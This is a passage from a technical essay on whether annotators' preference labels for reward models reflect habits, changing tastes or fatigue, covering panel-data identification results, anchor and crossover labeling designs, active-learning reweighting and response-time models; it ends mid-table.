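With only two labels per person, we can't distinguish a habit of repeating choices from fixed differences in preference between annotators. Suppose half the annotators choose the formal answer 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time, with no habits at all. The chance that a random annotator chooses the formal answer twice in a row is (0.8² + 0.2²) / 2 = 34%. Now suppose all annotators are alike. Each is equally likely to choose either answer first, then repeats the previous choice 68% of the time. The chance of two formal answers is 0.5 × 0.68, which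 is also 34%. The probabilities of the other three combinations match as well.

A developer who pooled the labels from the two fixed groups would find that annotators chose a formal answer 68% of the time after choosing a formal one and 32% of the time after choosing a chatty one. A logistic regression on the previous label would estimate that choosing a formal answer raises the log odds of choosing a formal answer next by about 1.5, although the true effect is zero. Heckman found the same error in studying women's employment, where methods that controlled poorly for differences between women greatly overstated the effect of past employment on later employment.

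A third label separates the two accounts:

| Three labels | Two fixed groups | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 52.0% | 46.2% |
| One switch, such as formal, formal, chatty | 32.0% | 43.5% |
| Two switches, such as formal, chatty, formal | 16.0% | 10.2% |

The chance that an annotator chooses three formal answers, for instance, is 26% with fixed groups and about 23.1% with the habit. The order of the labels is more informative. If tastes are fixed, one chatty choice among three is equally likely to come first, second or last. Annotators with the habit seldom switch to the other kind of answer and then straight back. Among annotators whose three labels aren't all the same, the odd one out comes in the middle a third of the time with fixed groups and 19% of the time with the habit. Detecting this difference at the 5% level with 80% probability would take about 145 annotators.

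*Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) describes a general version of this test. If each person has a stable type and nothing carries over between periods, shuffling the periods in which a person faced the same situation shouldn't change the probability of the sequence. The paper cautions that failing the test doesn't identify the cause. Habit would cause a failure, but so would tastes that change by themselves.

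Changing tastes can produce labels that are impossible to tell apart from those produced by the habit, however many labels each annotator gives. Suppose annotators are always in either a formal mood or a chatty mood, choose accordingly, and have a 32% chance of switching moods between comparisons, whatever they have just chosen. Half start in each mood. Their first label is then equally likely to be formal or chatty, and each later label repeats the one before it 68% of the time. Every sequence of labels therefore has the same probability as it does with the habit, even though choosing formal answers makes people like them only with the habit.

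More generally, when every annotator sees the same sequence of pairs, preferences that don't depend on past choices can explain any pattern of labels. For each full sequence of labels, one can suppose that the annotators who produced it were always going to prefer those responses at those moments. This explanation may be far-fetched, but it fits the data perfectly, and only data in which the earlier pairs vary could contradict it.

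Changing tastes are a problem in practice as well as in theory. In Heckman's data, the unmeasured influences on employment changed gradually instead of staying fixed for each woman. After Heckman allowed for this, past employment still had a substantial effect on later employment for women beyond childbearing age, but the estimates suggested only a weak effect for younger women.

### What theorems about repeated choice prove

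Heckman handles lasting differences between people by giving each person a separate baseline. This works when each person provides a long record, but it can give badly wrong estimates when the record is short. Suppose each annotator labels the same pair in January and March, and drift adds δ to everyone's log odds of choosing a. If a developer uses maximum likelihood to fit δ together with a baseline for every annotator, the estimate of δ converges to 2δ, even as the number of annotators grows.

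The error comes from the baselines. Annotators who give the same label twice contribute nothing to the estimate of δ, because an extreme baseline fits both labels whatever δ is. For an annotator who switches, the best-fitting baseline is −δ/2. With that baseline, each of the two labels in a switch toward *a* has probability σ(δ/2), so the fit sets σ(δ/2) equal to the share of switches that go toward *a*. But the true share is σ(δ), so the estimate of δ is twice its true value. Statisticians call this the incidental parameter problem.

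A statistic that doesn't depend on the annotators' baselines avoids this problem. For drift, one such statistic is the share of switches that go toward a. If that share is 60%, then δ = ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

For a habit, the equivalent takes four labels. Let p be the chance that an annotator chooses a formal answer after a formal one, and q the chance after a chatty one. Suppose the habit adds γ to the log odds, so that the odds p / (1 − p) are e^γ times the odds q / (1 − q). Now compare two sequences that start and end the same way. After the opening formal choice,

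formal, formal, chatty, chatty has probability p(1 − p)(1 − q), and

formal, chatty, formal, chatty has probability (1 − p)q(1 − p).

Their ratio is p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) = e^γ, which does not depend on the annotator's own taste. If annotators have no habit of repeating their last choice, the two sequences are equally common in any mixture of people. If they repeat it 68% of the time out of habit, the unbroken sequence is about 4.5 times as common.

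Honoré and Kyriazidou (2000), in *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models with Lagged Dependent Variables*, extended this argument to choices that also depend on other features, such as how much longer one response is than the other. Earlier work had shown that three observations per person aren't enough to identify such a model. Honoré and Kyriazidou prove that four are enough to identify both the strength of the habit and the weights on the features, without any assumption about how tastes vary between people. Their basic result has several conditions:

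- The random part of each choice follows the logistic formula and is independent from one choice to the next.
- Only the latest choice has a carry-over effect, and its strength is the same for everyone.
- For some people, the third and fourth comparisons have the same features, or nearly the same, while the difference between the second and third varies enough.
- There is no separate effect for each date.

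If researchers replace the logistic formula with the weaker assumption that a higher reward makes a choice more likely, Honoré and Kyriazidou's method can recover the habit and the weights only up to scale. They could then learn that the habit matters twice as much as a given difference in length, but not how much either matters in absolute terms. Even with the logistic formula, the method's estimates improve more slowly than ordinary ones as the number of people grows, because it relies on people whose third and fourth comparisons nearly match.

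Two of these conditions fit preference labeling poorly. Ruling out date effects means assuming that annotators' preferences don't drift together, but a developer would want to find out whether they do. Requiring independent randomness excludes moods that last from one comparison to the next, and such moods can produce exactly the same pattern of labels as a habit. Honoré and Kyriazidou acknowledge that the independence assumption is a weakness of their approach.

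Later work relaxes some of the conditions but has limits of its own. *Identification of Dynamic Binary Response Models* (Khan, Ponomareva and Tamer, 2021) allows for date effects, but in general it gives a set of possible values for the habit instead of a single one. *Revisiting Panel Data Discrete Choice Models with Lagged Dependent Variables* (Dobronyi, Ouyang and Yang, 2023) allows time trends of any form and still gives a single value, but the argument relies on extreme values of a feature that varies freely. *Moment Conditions for Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (Honoré and Weidner, 2020) shows that learning at the usual speed is possible in many more logistic models than economists had realized. Dano and colleagues extend that approach to choices among more than two options, which again requires at least three choices after the first.

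All the results that give a single value for the habit are weaker if people also differ in how habit-prone they are. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018), short records don't identify a model in which people can differ in every respect. For example, annotators who choose a formal answer every time never show what they would do after a chatty one. Suppose they make up half the group, and the other half have no habit. The average effect of the last choice is zero if the constant choosers would still choose formal answers after a chatty one, and 50 percentage points if they would switch to chatty answers for good, but the labels are the same in both cases. *Average and Quantile Effects in Nonseparable Panel Models* (2009) therefore gives only upper and lower bounds on the average effect, and it too leaves out date effects.

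Even under ideal conditions, labels may not show which choice is habit-forming. Suppose annotators have no initial leaning, and each formal choice adds 0.8 to the log odds of choosing a formal answer next time. They then choose a formal answer 69% of the time after a formal one and 50% of the time after a chatty one. The percentages are the same if annotators instead naturally lean toward formal answers by 0.8 and each chatty choice cancels that leaning for the next comparison. This is an example of another ambiguity that Dano and colleagues list, and they remove it by picking one past choice as the reference. The difference would matter to a developer who wants to know what a new annotator prefers, because that annotator would have no preference in the first case and would choose formal answers 69% of the time in the second. An annotator's first label might settle the question, but these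 models take the first recorded choice as given and don't account for it.

Frick and colleagues approach the problem from the other side. They ask which patterns of choice are compatible with preferences that change over time but never in response to past choices. Their theorem gives four conditions that hold if and only if such preferences can reproduce the data:

- Adding an option that takes no customers from the chosen one doesn't alter what those who chose it do next.
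- Choosing an option outright and choosing a lottery ticket for it reveal the same thing about a person, so the same choices should follow.
- After any given history, choices satisfy the usual requirements for people who maximize a randomly varying utility.
- Small changes to a past menu don't lead to completely unrelated later choices.

Satisfying all four conditions doesn't show that past choices had no influence, only that the data don't require one.

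The theorem also assumes much richer data than labeling provides. It requires that people choose among lotteries and that the researcher know the exact choice probabilities for a wide range of menus. Testing the first condition, which rules out mere-exposure effects, means comparing a menu with a larger one that contains it. Annotators always choose between exactly two responses, so no menu contains another and the condition can't fail. Frick and colleagues note that Chen and Risen's criticism of the free-choice experiments also centers on the distinction between past choices that shape preferences and those that only reveal them.

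### Histories that never repeat

The models in these theorems summarize the past in a few quantities, usually just the latest choice. Without such a summary, a developer would need many labels from annotators with the same history, and shared histories are even rarer when annotators see the comparisons in different orders. Ten comparisons drawn from a pool of 100 can come in 100 × 99 × … × 91 orders, or about 6 × 10^19. If everyone on Earth labeled ten comparisons drawn at random, there would be about a 40% chance that at least two people saw the same ten in the same order. Those people would share a history only if they also made the same choices.

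When each history occurs only once, an unrestricted model can fit any set of labels. For each history, it can assign an arbitrarily large reward gap in favor of the response the annotator chose, which gives every label in the dataset a probability close to 1. Its predictions for new histories remain unconstrained, so a perfect fit to the data is no evidence that the model has learned how history affects preferences.

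This limit is practical, because with a fixed pool of comparisons, infinitely many annotators would eventually repeat every history. But developers keep adding new responses, and a history that contains a new response can't have occurred before. An annotator also can't return to an earlier history, because by the time they label a pair again, they have seen more than they had the first time.

A summary such as a running average gets around this by treating some histories as equivalent, but labels can test that assumption only for combinations of history and pair that occur. Frick and colleagues call the general problem limited observability, and illustrate it with parents who choose one of two elementary schools and then choose after-school care. At one school, 30% of parents choose a private center from three options, while at the other only 20% choose it from two. If the two groups of parents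 were alike, an extra option couldn't make the private center more popular. But different parents chose the two schools, and no one observes what the first school's parents would have done with the second school's options.

The same gap appears when annotators label a conversation turn by turn. If 70% of those who picked a warm reply then pick the warmer continuation, the labels don't show what they would have picked if the conversation had continued from the colder reply.

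### A changed reward or a changed way of choosing

So far, the reward and the way annotators act on it have had fairly specific forms. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what can be learned from behavior when neither is known. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, their term for whatever turns the reward into behavior, including the person's biases and mistakes. The observed behavior is p(R).

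The argument assumes an observer who already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching longer would teach the observer nothing. A situation can include the person's whole history. But the observer assumes nothing about how rational the person is. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward, because for every reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behavior regardless.

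A planner that ignores the reward sounds like a trick, but more ordinary versions of the problem arise whenever preferences seem to drift. Take the earlier example of an annotator who chooses the thorough answer over the concise one 80% of the time in the first week and 20% by the fourth. Let the probability be σ(gap + lean), where the gap is the reward of the thorough answer minus that of the concise one, and the lean is a tendency that has nothing to do with reward. At least four accounts fit:

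| Account | Gap in weeks 1 and 4 | Lean toward thorough answers in weeks 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator's taste changed | 1.39, −1.39 | 0, 0 |
| The annotator got tired and began picking the shorter text | 1.39, 1.39 | 0, −2.77 |
| The annotator at first mistook length for quality | −1.39, −1.39 | 2.77, 0 |
| The annotator never had a preference | 0, 0 | 1.39, −1.39 |

All four accounts give the same probability to every label, so a developer cannot use the labels to choose between them. Yet a developer who attributes the shift to fatigue should reward thorough answers, while one who thinks the annotator was mistaken at first should reward concise ones.

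Armstrong and Mindermann find that simplicity favors the wrong explanations here, although scientists generally rely on it to choose among the many explanations that fit the same data. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that any pair of planner and reward produces the behavior when one applies the planner to the reward. A program for the pair is therefore almost a program for the behavior, and no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. But a few short extra instructions turn a description of the behavior into any of three absurd pairs:

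- a person who wants nothing and has a planner that produces the behavior anyway;
- a perfectly rational person whose only reward is for doing exactly what they do;
- a perfectly irrational person who always does what they like least.

These pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart in which the person wants the opposite and acts to get as little of it as possible. The counterpart adds only two minus signs, so a preference for simple explanations can't rule it out either.

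The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program, so the proof applies only to languages in which the few operations it uses are short. This seems a mild requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They point out, for example, that a full account of someone's biases would have to specify why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation ties with the absurd ones, so simplicity still doesn't pick it out.

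An unrestricted history-dependent reward r(a; h) attributes every regularity in the labels to what the annotator values at that moment, just as one could explain any behavior by assuming a rational person who is rewarded for whatever they do. If tired annotators pick the shorter text, the model fits this as an increase in the value they place on short texts. The model can predict labels very well without helping to decide which ones to trust.

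People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior, and which no one could derive from observation alone. One example is the assumption that labels from the eighth hour of a shift are less trustworthy than labels from the first. Asking annotators which labels they stand by would help only if developers also assume that the answers are reliable, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such self-assessments change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. They don't regard the problem as hopeless, because developers can assume more than simplicity without assuming that people are rational apart from random noise.

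Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how much such assumptions can achieve. In their example, a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid as quickly as possible, and a person prefers a short path that moves left to a longer one that moves right. The person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, next to the treasure. What a developer learns from this choice depends on the assumed way of choosing:

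- If people add up the rewards along each path, the person prefers the left path because it has fewer costly steps.
- If people judge how good each decision was, and know how the grid works, there must be a large reward on the left.
- If people add up the rewards along the path and then add a value V for what they expect to happen afterwards, the person may simply expect the left path to lead to the treasure.

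Only the last account allows for the mistaken belief. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms, it separates what a person wants from what they believe. The first axiom is that the person's preferences over complete futures follow some reward. The second is that their preference between two partial paths matches their preference between the futures they imagine following from each. If r and V together reproduce the person's choices between partial paths, then r correctly represents their goals, even if their beliefs are wrong.

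Separating r from V requires comparisons between many paths that start, end and overlap in different places. An annotator who compares two finished answers reveals only the sum r + V for each. Suppose the annotator stops choosing answers with citations after finding several invented ones. The annotator may now expect citations to mislead users, which lowers V, or may have come to dislike citations, which lowers r.

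## Labeling designs and assumptions that restore identifiability

Developers can settle some of these ambiguities by planning who labels which comparisons, and when. Settling others requires assumptions that no design can test, such as the assumption that annotators' labels are more trustworthy when they are rested.

### A separate random order for each annotator

When all annotators see the same comparisons in the same order, any bias from earlier items affects them all. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each annotator a separate random order, which turns this shared bias into independent noise.

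When people give ratings, averaging removes this noise if earlier items raise and lower scores equally. Comparisons are more complicated because the influence passes through the logistic function. Suppose the true reward gap between a and b is g, and earlier items add a disturbance e, so an annotator chooses a with probability σ(g + e). Assume that e doesn't depend on the current pair and is symmetric, meaning that +e is as likely as −e. The average probability of choosing a is then

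[σ(g + e) + σ(g − e)] / 2 = 0.5 + [σ(g + e) − σ(e − g)] / 2,

because σ(g − e) = 1 − σ(e − g). Since σ always rises, the last bracket is positive exactly when g is positive. This holds for a disturbance of any size, so with enough annotators the majority chooses the response with the higher reward.

The estimated gap is still too small, for the same reason that a strong side bias shrinks it even when developers randomize the sides. If earlier items add 2 to the gap or subtract 2 from it with equal probability, a true gap of 0.85 is estimated as 0.38.

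Even the direction can be wrong when history changes the weights on features, because the disturbance then depends on the current pair. In the earlier example, A leads B by 1 in accuracy and 2 in length, and the weight on length is 0.5 − 1.5L, where L is the recent share of long answers. If 20% of the answers in the pool are long, L stays near 0.2 in a typical random order, and annotators choose A about 80% of the time. If 80% of the answers are long, they choose A only about 40% of the time. Two developers who both randomize perfectly could therefore rank A and B differently if they use different pools.

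Random orders therefore identify the average choice over the histories that a particular pool produces. They also let developers measure some effects of history, because they randomize what each annotator reads before a given pair. If annotators who happened to read mostly long answers choose differently from those who read mostly short ones, the reading caused the difference. But random orders don't randomize annotators' earlier choices, so a link between earlier and later choices could still come from lasting differences in taste.

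### Anchor comparisons

Annotators can label a comparison only after its responses exist, so its position in the labeling order can't be fully random. If a new version of the chatbot arrives in week 4, a change in the labels after that could come from the new responses or from a shift in the annotators' preferences.

Examination boards face a similar problem. Suppose an examiner's average mark falls from 62 in June to 58 in July. The examiner may have become stricter, or the July scripts may have been weaker. To find out, the board can mix some June scripts into the July pile. If those scripts averaged 65 the first time and 62 the second time, the examiner has become 3 points stricter, and the July scripts are about 1 point weaker. Statistical models of rater drift extend this to many examiners by treating each mark as the script's quality minus the examiner's severity at the time. Shared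 scripts link the examiners, so the model can put all their marks on one scale.

An anchor comparison is a pair of responses that developers repeat across positions, sessions or annotators, and it serves the same purpose as a shared script. General severity affects both responses equally and cancels out when annotators compare them, so the anchor measures changes in the gap between how annotators value the two responses.

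Repeating anchor comparisons during labeling can correct the ranking error from the previous section, where reliability halved partway through a dataset and c's true lead of 1.2 over b looked like 0.6, less than a's lead of 0.85. Suppose an anchor comparison split 90–10 early on and 75–25 later. Its log odds have halved, so the developer can double c's measured lead to 1.2 and correctly rank c above a. This assumes that reliability fell by the same factor on every pair.

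Developers need several anchor comparisons if the weights annotators place on features have changed. Suppose the responses in one anchor comparison differ only in accuracy, by 1, and annotators choose the more accurate one 73% of the time in both week 1 and week 4. The responses in another differ only in length, by 2, and the longer one's share falls from 73% to 27%. The weight on accuracy has stayed at 1, while the weight on length has fallen from 0.5 to −0.5. Now suppose annotators split evenly in week 4 on a new pair in which one response leads by 1 in accuracy and 2 in length. Under the week 1 weights, that response's reward would have been higher by 2, and annotators would have chosen it 88% of the time. This correction misses changes in the weight on any feature that the anchor comparisons don't vary, such as warmth.

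The analogy with examinations is imperfect because an exam board treats the quality of a script as fixed and any change in its mark as the examiner's error. The text of an anchor comparison is also fixed, but annotators may have good reasons to value it differently over time. Researchers can therefore use anchors to measure how labels in week 4 differ from those in week 1, but not to determine which week's labels are right.

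Recruiting annotators at different times can help separate the effect of the date from the effect of experience on the project. Suppose annotators who began in week 1 choose one side of an anchor comparison 70% of the time at first and 60% by week 4. If annotators who join in week 4 also choose it 60% of the time, something about the date is probably responsible. If they choose it 70% of the time, experience is the likelier cause. The two groups of recruits have to be similar, and developers should compare the experienced annotators' week 4 labels with the same people's early labels, since those who quit may have had different preferences.

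### Crossover designs

Anchor comparisons can reveal a change in preferences without showing which earlier items caused it. Medical researchers face a similar problem in crossover trials, where each patient takes several treatments in turn and one may still be acting when the next begins. They balance the order so that each treatment follows every other equally often.

Four comparisons, P, Q, R and S, need only four orders:

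| Group of annotators | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | S | R |
| 2 | Q | R | P | S |
| 3 | R | S | Q | P |
| 4 | S | P | R | Q |

Each comparison appears once in every position and once directly after each of the others. A developer who assigns annotators to the groups at random can then fit

log odds of choosing the longer response = effect of the pair + effect of the position + carry-over from the previous pair.

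The design identifies differences between carry-over effects. If annotators choose the longer response 45% of the time after P and 55% after Q, with the pair and position held equal, P's carry-over effect is 0.4 lower than Q's in log-odds. P may have made annotators less likely to choose long responses, or Q may have made them more likely to.

The formula assumes that carry-over lasts for one comparison and is the same whichever pair comes next. Medical trials often leave time between treatments for the first to wear off. Labeling projects could use breaks or unrelated comparisons, but nobody knows how many would be enough to remove the carry-over. Measuring an effect that builds up over 50 long answers would require a different experiment, in which annotators read long blocks of different material before labeling the same test pairs.

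A crossover design also varies only what annotators see, not what they choose. To vary their choices, developers could adapt Alós-Ferrer and Granic's gambling experiment. Two groups would compare the same formal answer with a chatty one, which would be plainly worse in the first group and plainly better in the second. Nearly everyone in the first group would then choose the formal answer, and nearly everyone in the second would reject it. If the first group went on to choose formal answers to other prompts more often than the second, the earlier choice might be the cause. But the second group would also have read a better example of chatty writing, which could explain the same difference.

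### Planned repeats and the memory problem

An anchor comparison is most informative about individuals when the same person labels it twice. Ghafouri and colleagues say that testing whether judgments are stable over time requires repeating items across sessions. Testing for sensitivity to wording requires equivalent items in different words, and testing for order effects requires presenting items in random order. They accept that doing this for a whole dataset is expensive and suggest repeating a small subset, though how small it can be is an open question.

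The obvious objection is that annotators remember their first answer and repeat it. If they do this on a share m of the repeats, and judge the rest afresh, the measured change is

(1 − m)(p₁ − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the true choice probabilities on the two occasions. With m = 0.4, a fall of 5 percentage points looks like a fall of 3. Memory hides part of the drift but does not reverse its direction.

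To keep annotators from relying on their earlier answers when a comparison is repeated, the simplest methods are to wait longer, put many other comparisons in between, and hide the earlier answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does all three. Swapping the positions of the two responses prevents annotators from repeating an answer by remembering only which side they clicked. Developers can also ask at the end which pairs annotators recognized. Rewording the responses makes them harder to recognize, but any change in the label could then come from the new wording rather than a change in preference.

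Randomly varying the interval before a pair is repeated, say between a day, a week and a month, helps distinguish drift from forgetting. If annotators are only forgetting their first answers, contradictions become more common as the interval grows, but switches in the two directions stay balanced. An imbalance that grows with the interval points to drift, although the growth alone doesn't show when the drift happened. Preferences might have changed on the first day, while annotators kept repeating the answers they remembered. Showing the pair for the first time to other annotators at the same stage of their work would avoid this problem, because they have no earlier answer to remember.

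### How many labels a check needs

Small changes take many labels to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of independent labels needed at each of two positions is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 70% to 65%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370 labels at each position and 2,740 in total. Detecting a fall half as large would take about 5,400 labels at each position.

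Developers can pool several anchor comparisons to reach these numbers, as long as they count changes in a common direction. They will need more labels if each person provides many. For example, if different people label at the two positions, each person provides ten labels, and the correlation between one person's labels is 0.1, developers need 1.9 times as many labels, or about 2,600 at each position.

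If the share falls steadily over a session, detecting the trend takes about a third as many labels when the anchor comparisons are placed only at the start and end as when they are spread evenly. But this design would miss a shift that comes and goes in between, which labels in the middle would reveal.

Having the same person label a pair twice can require fewer labels, because stable differences in taste cancel out. Suppose 15% of annotators switch from a to b and 10% switch from b to a, for the same net fall of 5 points. About 780 people labeling the pair twice would be enough, for a total of 1,560 labels. If annotators answer 40% of the repeats from memory, about 1,300 people are needed, and most of the saving disappears.

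### When earlier labels determine the next comparison

In active learning, an algorithm uses the labels collected so far to pick the comparison that should improve the reward model most, often one where both responses are predicted to be about equally likely to be preferred. This can reduce the number of labels needed, but it breaks the randomization because the next pair depends on the annotator's earlier choices.

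Suppose annotators all have the same preferences and their earlier choices don't affect later ones. After someone chooses a formal answer, the algorithm shows a pair in which the formal answer wins only 30% of the time. After a chatty choice, it shows one in which the formal answer wins 70% of the time. Annotators will switch styles 70% of the time, as if they were trying to balance their answers. Adjusting for the reward gap in each pair would remove this false pattern, but the reward model is still learning those gaps.

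Developers can correct for the selection if they know how likely each annotator was to be shown the pair. Suppose half of the annotators have a history that leads them to choose option a 70% of the time, and the other half have a history that leads them to choose it 50% of the time. The average is 60%. If the algorithm shows the pair to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, option a's share of the labels is 66%. Weighting each label by one over its probability of selection (1.25 for the first group and 5 for the second) restores the 60%. The weighting adds noise, so 100 labels weighted this way are about as precise as 64 equally weighted ones.

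For this to work, developers need to log the following at every step:

- the pairs the algorithm could have shown, and the probability it gave to each
- the version of the reward model that produced those probabilities
- the annotator's identity, full sequence of pairs and choices, session and times
- which response appeared on which side

If an algorithm always picks the single most informative pair, every other pair has no chance of being selected, and weighting cannot recover the missing labels. Reserving perhaps a tenth of the comparisons for random selection avoids this.

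Even then, the weights above correct only for who saw the current pair, and the annotators' histories still depend on which pairs active learning chose. Estimating what people would choose after a fully random sequence requires a weight with one factor for every earlier comparison, and after dozens of comparisons a few labels can carry nearly all the weight. A separate group of annotators who see only random sequences would give a more reliable estimate.

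Conversations labeled turn by turn have the same problem. A developer could occasionally continue the conversation from the response the annotator rejected, to see how people who prefer a warm reply make their next choice after receiving a colder one.

### What response times can separate

Response times could help tell a weaker preference from a less careful choice. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence for one option or the other and chooses when the total reaches a boundary at +k or −k. "Drift" here means the average rate v at which the evidence moves, which is the reward gap, and not a change in preferences. A more cautious person has a larger k.

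Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, start from two standard formulas for this model:

P(first response chosen) = σ(2kv)

average decision time = k × tanh(kv) / v.

Without decision times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry with 2k as the reliability parameter, and choices identify only the product kv. If choosing the first response counts as +1 and choosing the second as −1, the average choice is tanh(kv). Dividing this by the average decision time gives v/k, which together with kv determines k and v separately.

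Suppose the share choosing a falls from 70% to 60%, and decisions originally took 10 seconds on average. If the preference weakened while caution stayed the same, the average time should rise slightly, to about 10.5 seconds. If annotators became less cautious while the preference stayed the same, the average time should fall to about 2.4 seconds.

Response times can't always identify fatigue, though. A tired annotator may notice less of the difference between two responses each second, which lowers v just as a weaker preference would. Practice can also speed people up without making them less careful, as it did in Hata and colleagues' image tasks.

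*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to recover an average reward from people with different preferences, even if each person gives only one anonymous label. The method multiplies each choice by a weight that depends on how long the choice took. In theory, it would correctly rank a first, without using the labels' dates, in the earlier example where the static Bradley-Terry model favored b.

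The method requires everyone to have the same boundary, which it estimates from the response times. If boundaries differ, the estimate approaches the lowest one in the group. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, so developers could treat early and late labels as two groups. If everyone spends the same fixed time reading before they start to decide, and the method doesn't account for this, the estimate grows without limit as data accumulates. Echenique and colleagues provide a correction for a fixed delay, but reading time varies with the person and the text.

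They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the similarity between the estimated preferences and the average of individual estimates was about 0.998 (1 is a perfect match), compared with about 0.994 when using choices alone. The gain is small, and these choices require far less reading than comparing chatbot responses does.

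For *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann and colleagues assumed only that an annotator's faster choices reflect stronger preferences. In simulations, their method matched the standard model with 61% to 83% of the data. They then ran the best test on text so far, using MultiPref, a public dataset of chatbot comparisons that records annotation times. They compared times only within the same annotator and between texts of similar length, but the times did not help. One likely reason is that the recorded times include answering extra questions about each pair.

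Four annotators labeled each pair in MultiPref, and their agreement was a better measure of preference strength. Using it raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points, but agreement can't reveal a change in taste that the annotators share.

Some theoretical claims for response times are also too strong. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* argues that a model cannot correctly adapt to a new person from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. However, the proof covers only a simplified one-layer network that must convert a summary of the choices into preferences by a fixed linear rule. Under the paper's own assumptions, ordinary logistic regression could recover the person's preferences from the same choices, so the proof shows a limit of that network rather than of what the labels identify.

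Sawarni and colleagues make a more convincing case that response times reduce the number of comparisons needed. When one response nearly always wins, further choices reveal little about the size of the reward gap between the two responses, but response times still vary with it. They prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, the error when learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that their method, which also uses response times, avoids this. The proof assumes that comparisons are drawn independently from one distribution, which active learning would violate.

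### What reading behavior adds

Response time is a single number for the whole comparison, whereas a record of how people read could show whether they skipped a response or hesitated between the two. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare chatbot responses that stayed blurred until the reader moved the mouse over them. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs.

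In 54% of comparisons, annotators reread a section, most often in the response they went on to choose. Annotators who agreed reread more often, while those who disagreed switched between the two responses more often and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Both groups read almost the same share of the words, so skimming is not in itself a sign of a bad label. Each person judged only ten pairs, too few to show how reading changes over a long session.

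Eye movements may indicate uncertainty better than response time does. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, tracked the eye movements of 30 people through 1,800 comparisons of AI-generated images. The number of times a person looked from one image to the other predicted with 66% accuracy whether they would report high confidence, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common answer.

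*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze, recorded while people used chatbots, to predict their preferences. On 695 side-by-side tasks, these signals raised prediction accuracy from 55% to 64%. The 64% figure may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers selected the most useful signals using all the data, including the parts they later tested the model on. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also reports better predictions from a reward model trained with gaze information.

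Predicting an annotator's choices more accurately doesn't show whether their preferences have changed. People look longer at what they are about to choose, so gaze can predict a choice whether it comes from a settled taste, a new one or a shortcut. A steady labeling pace is equally ambiguous. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) plotted how long annotators spent on each of 60 pairs of stories to check for fatigue, and kept one unusually fast annotator's labels partly because the pace stayed consistent. The consistent pace is evidence against rushing, but the annotator's taste in stories could have changed without affecting it.

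These signals are most useful alongside anchor comparisons. If an anchor's choice share shifts just as annotators stop reading the ends of responses, fatigue becomes a more plausible explanation. If the share shifts while their reading stays the same, a change in taste becomes more plausible, although neither pattern is proof.

### Designs and assumptions compared

| Design | Main assumption | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
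|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random orders | Earlier items add a symmetric disturbance that doesn't depend on the current pair | Which response has the higher reward | The size of the gap |
| Separate random orders, without that assumption | Chance alone determines the order | Average choices over the histories the pool produces | Choices after other histories |
| Anchor comparisons | The anchors vary every feature whose weight changes | How gaps and weights differ between dates or positions | Which date's labels to trust |
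| Anchor comparisons with new recruits | New and earlier recruits are alike | Whether a change comes from the date or from experience | What part of the experience caused it |
| Crossover design | Carry-over lasts one comparison and is the same for every following pair | Differences between the carry-over effects of earlier pairs | Effects that build up slowly |
| Planned repeats | Annotators judge at least some repeats afresh | The direction of the average change, and a minimum for its size | Whether taste or fatigue caused it |
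| Active learning with logged probabilities | Every relevant pair had a known, nonzero chance of selection | Choice shares corrected for who saw each pair | Choices after a random sequence, unless developers reweight whole histories |
| Response times | The drift-diffusion model holds, with a shared boundary and a known reading delay | Caution separately from the reward gap | Whether a smaller gap reflects weaker preference or poorer attention |
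| Reading behavior | Similar reading patterns mean similar things across annotators | Signs of hesitation or skipped text | Whether preferences changed |

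## Which moment's preferences the model should learn

Even if a developer knew r(a; h), the reward an annotator would give every response a after every possible history h, they would still have to decide which history's reward to train on. Keswani and colleagues ask whether, when people's answers change on the kidney choices in their study, a model should learn the earlier preference, the later one, an average, or something else.

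Three imaginary annotators show why the choice is hard. Each compares the same kind of pair throughout a project and changes halfway:

| What happens to the annotator | Comparison | Share choosing the first option, before and after | Reward gap at first | Latest gap | Average gap |
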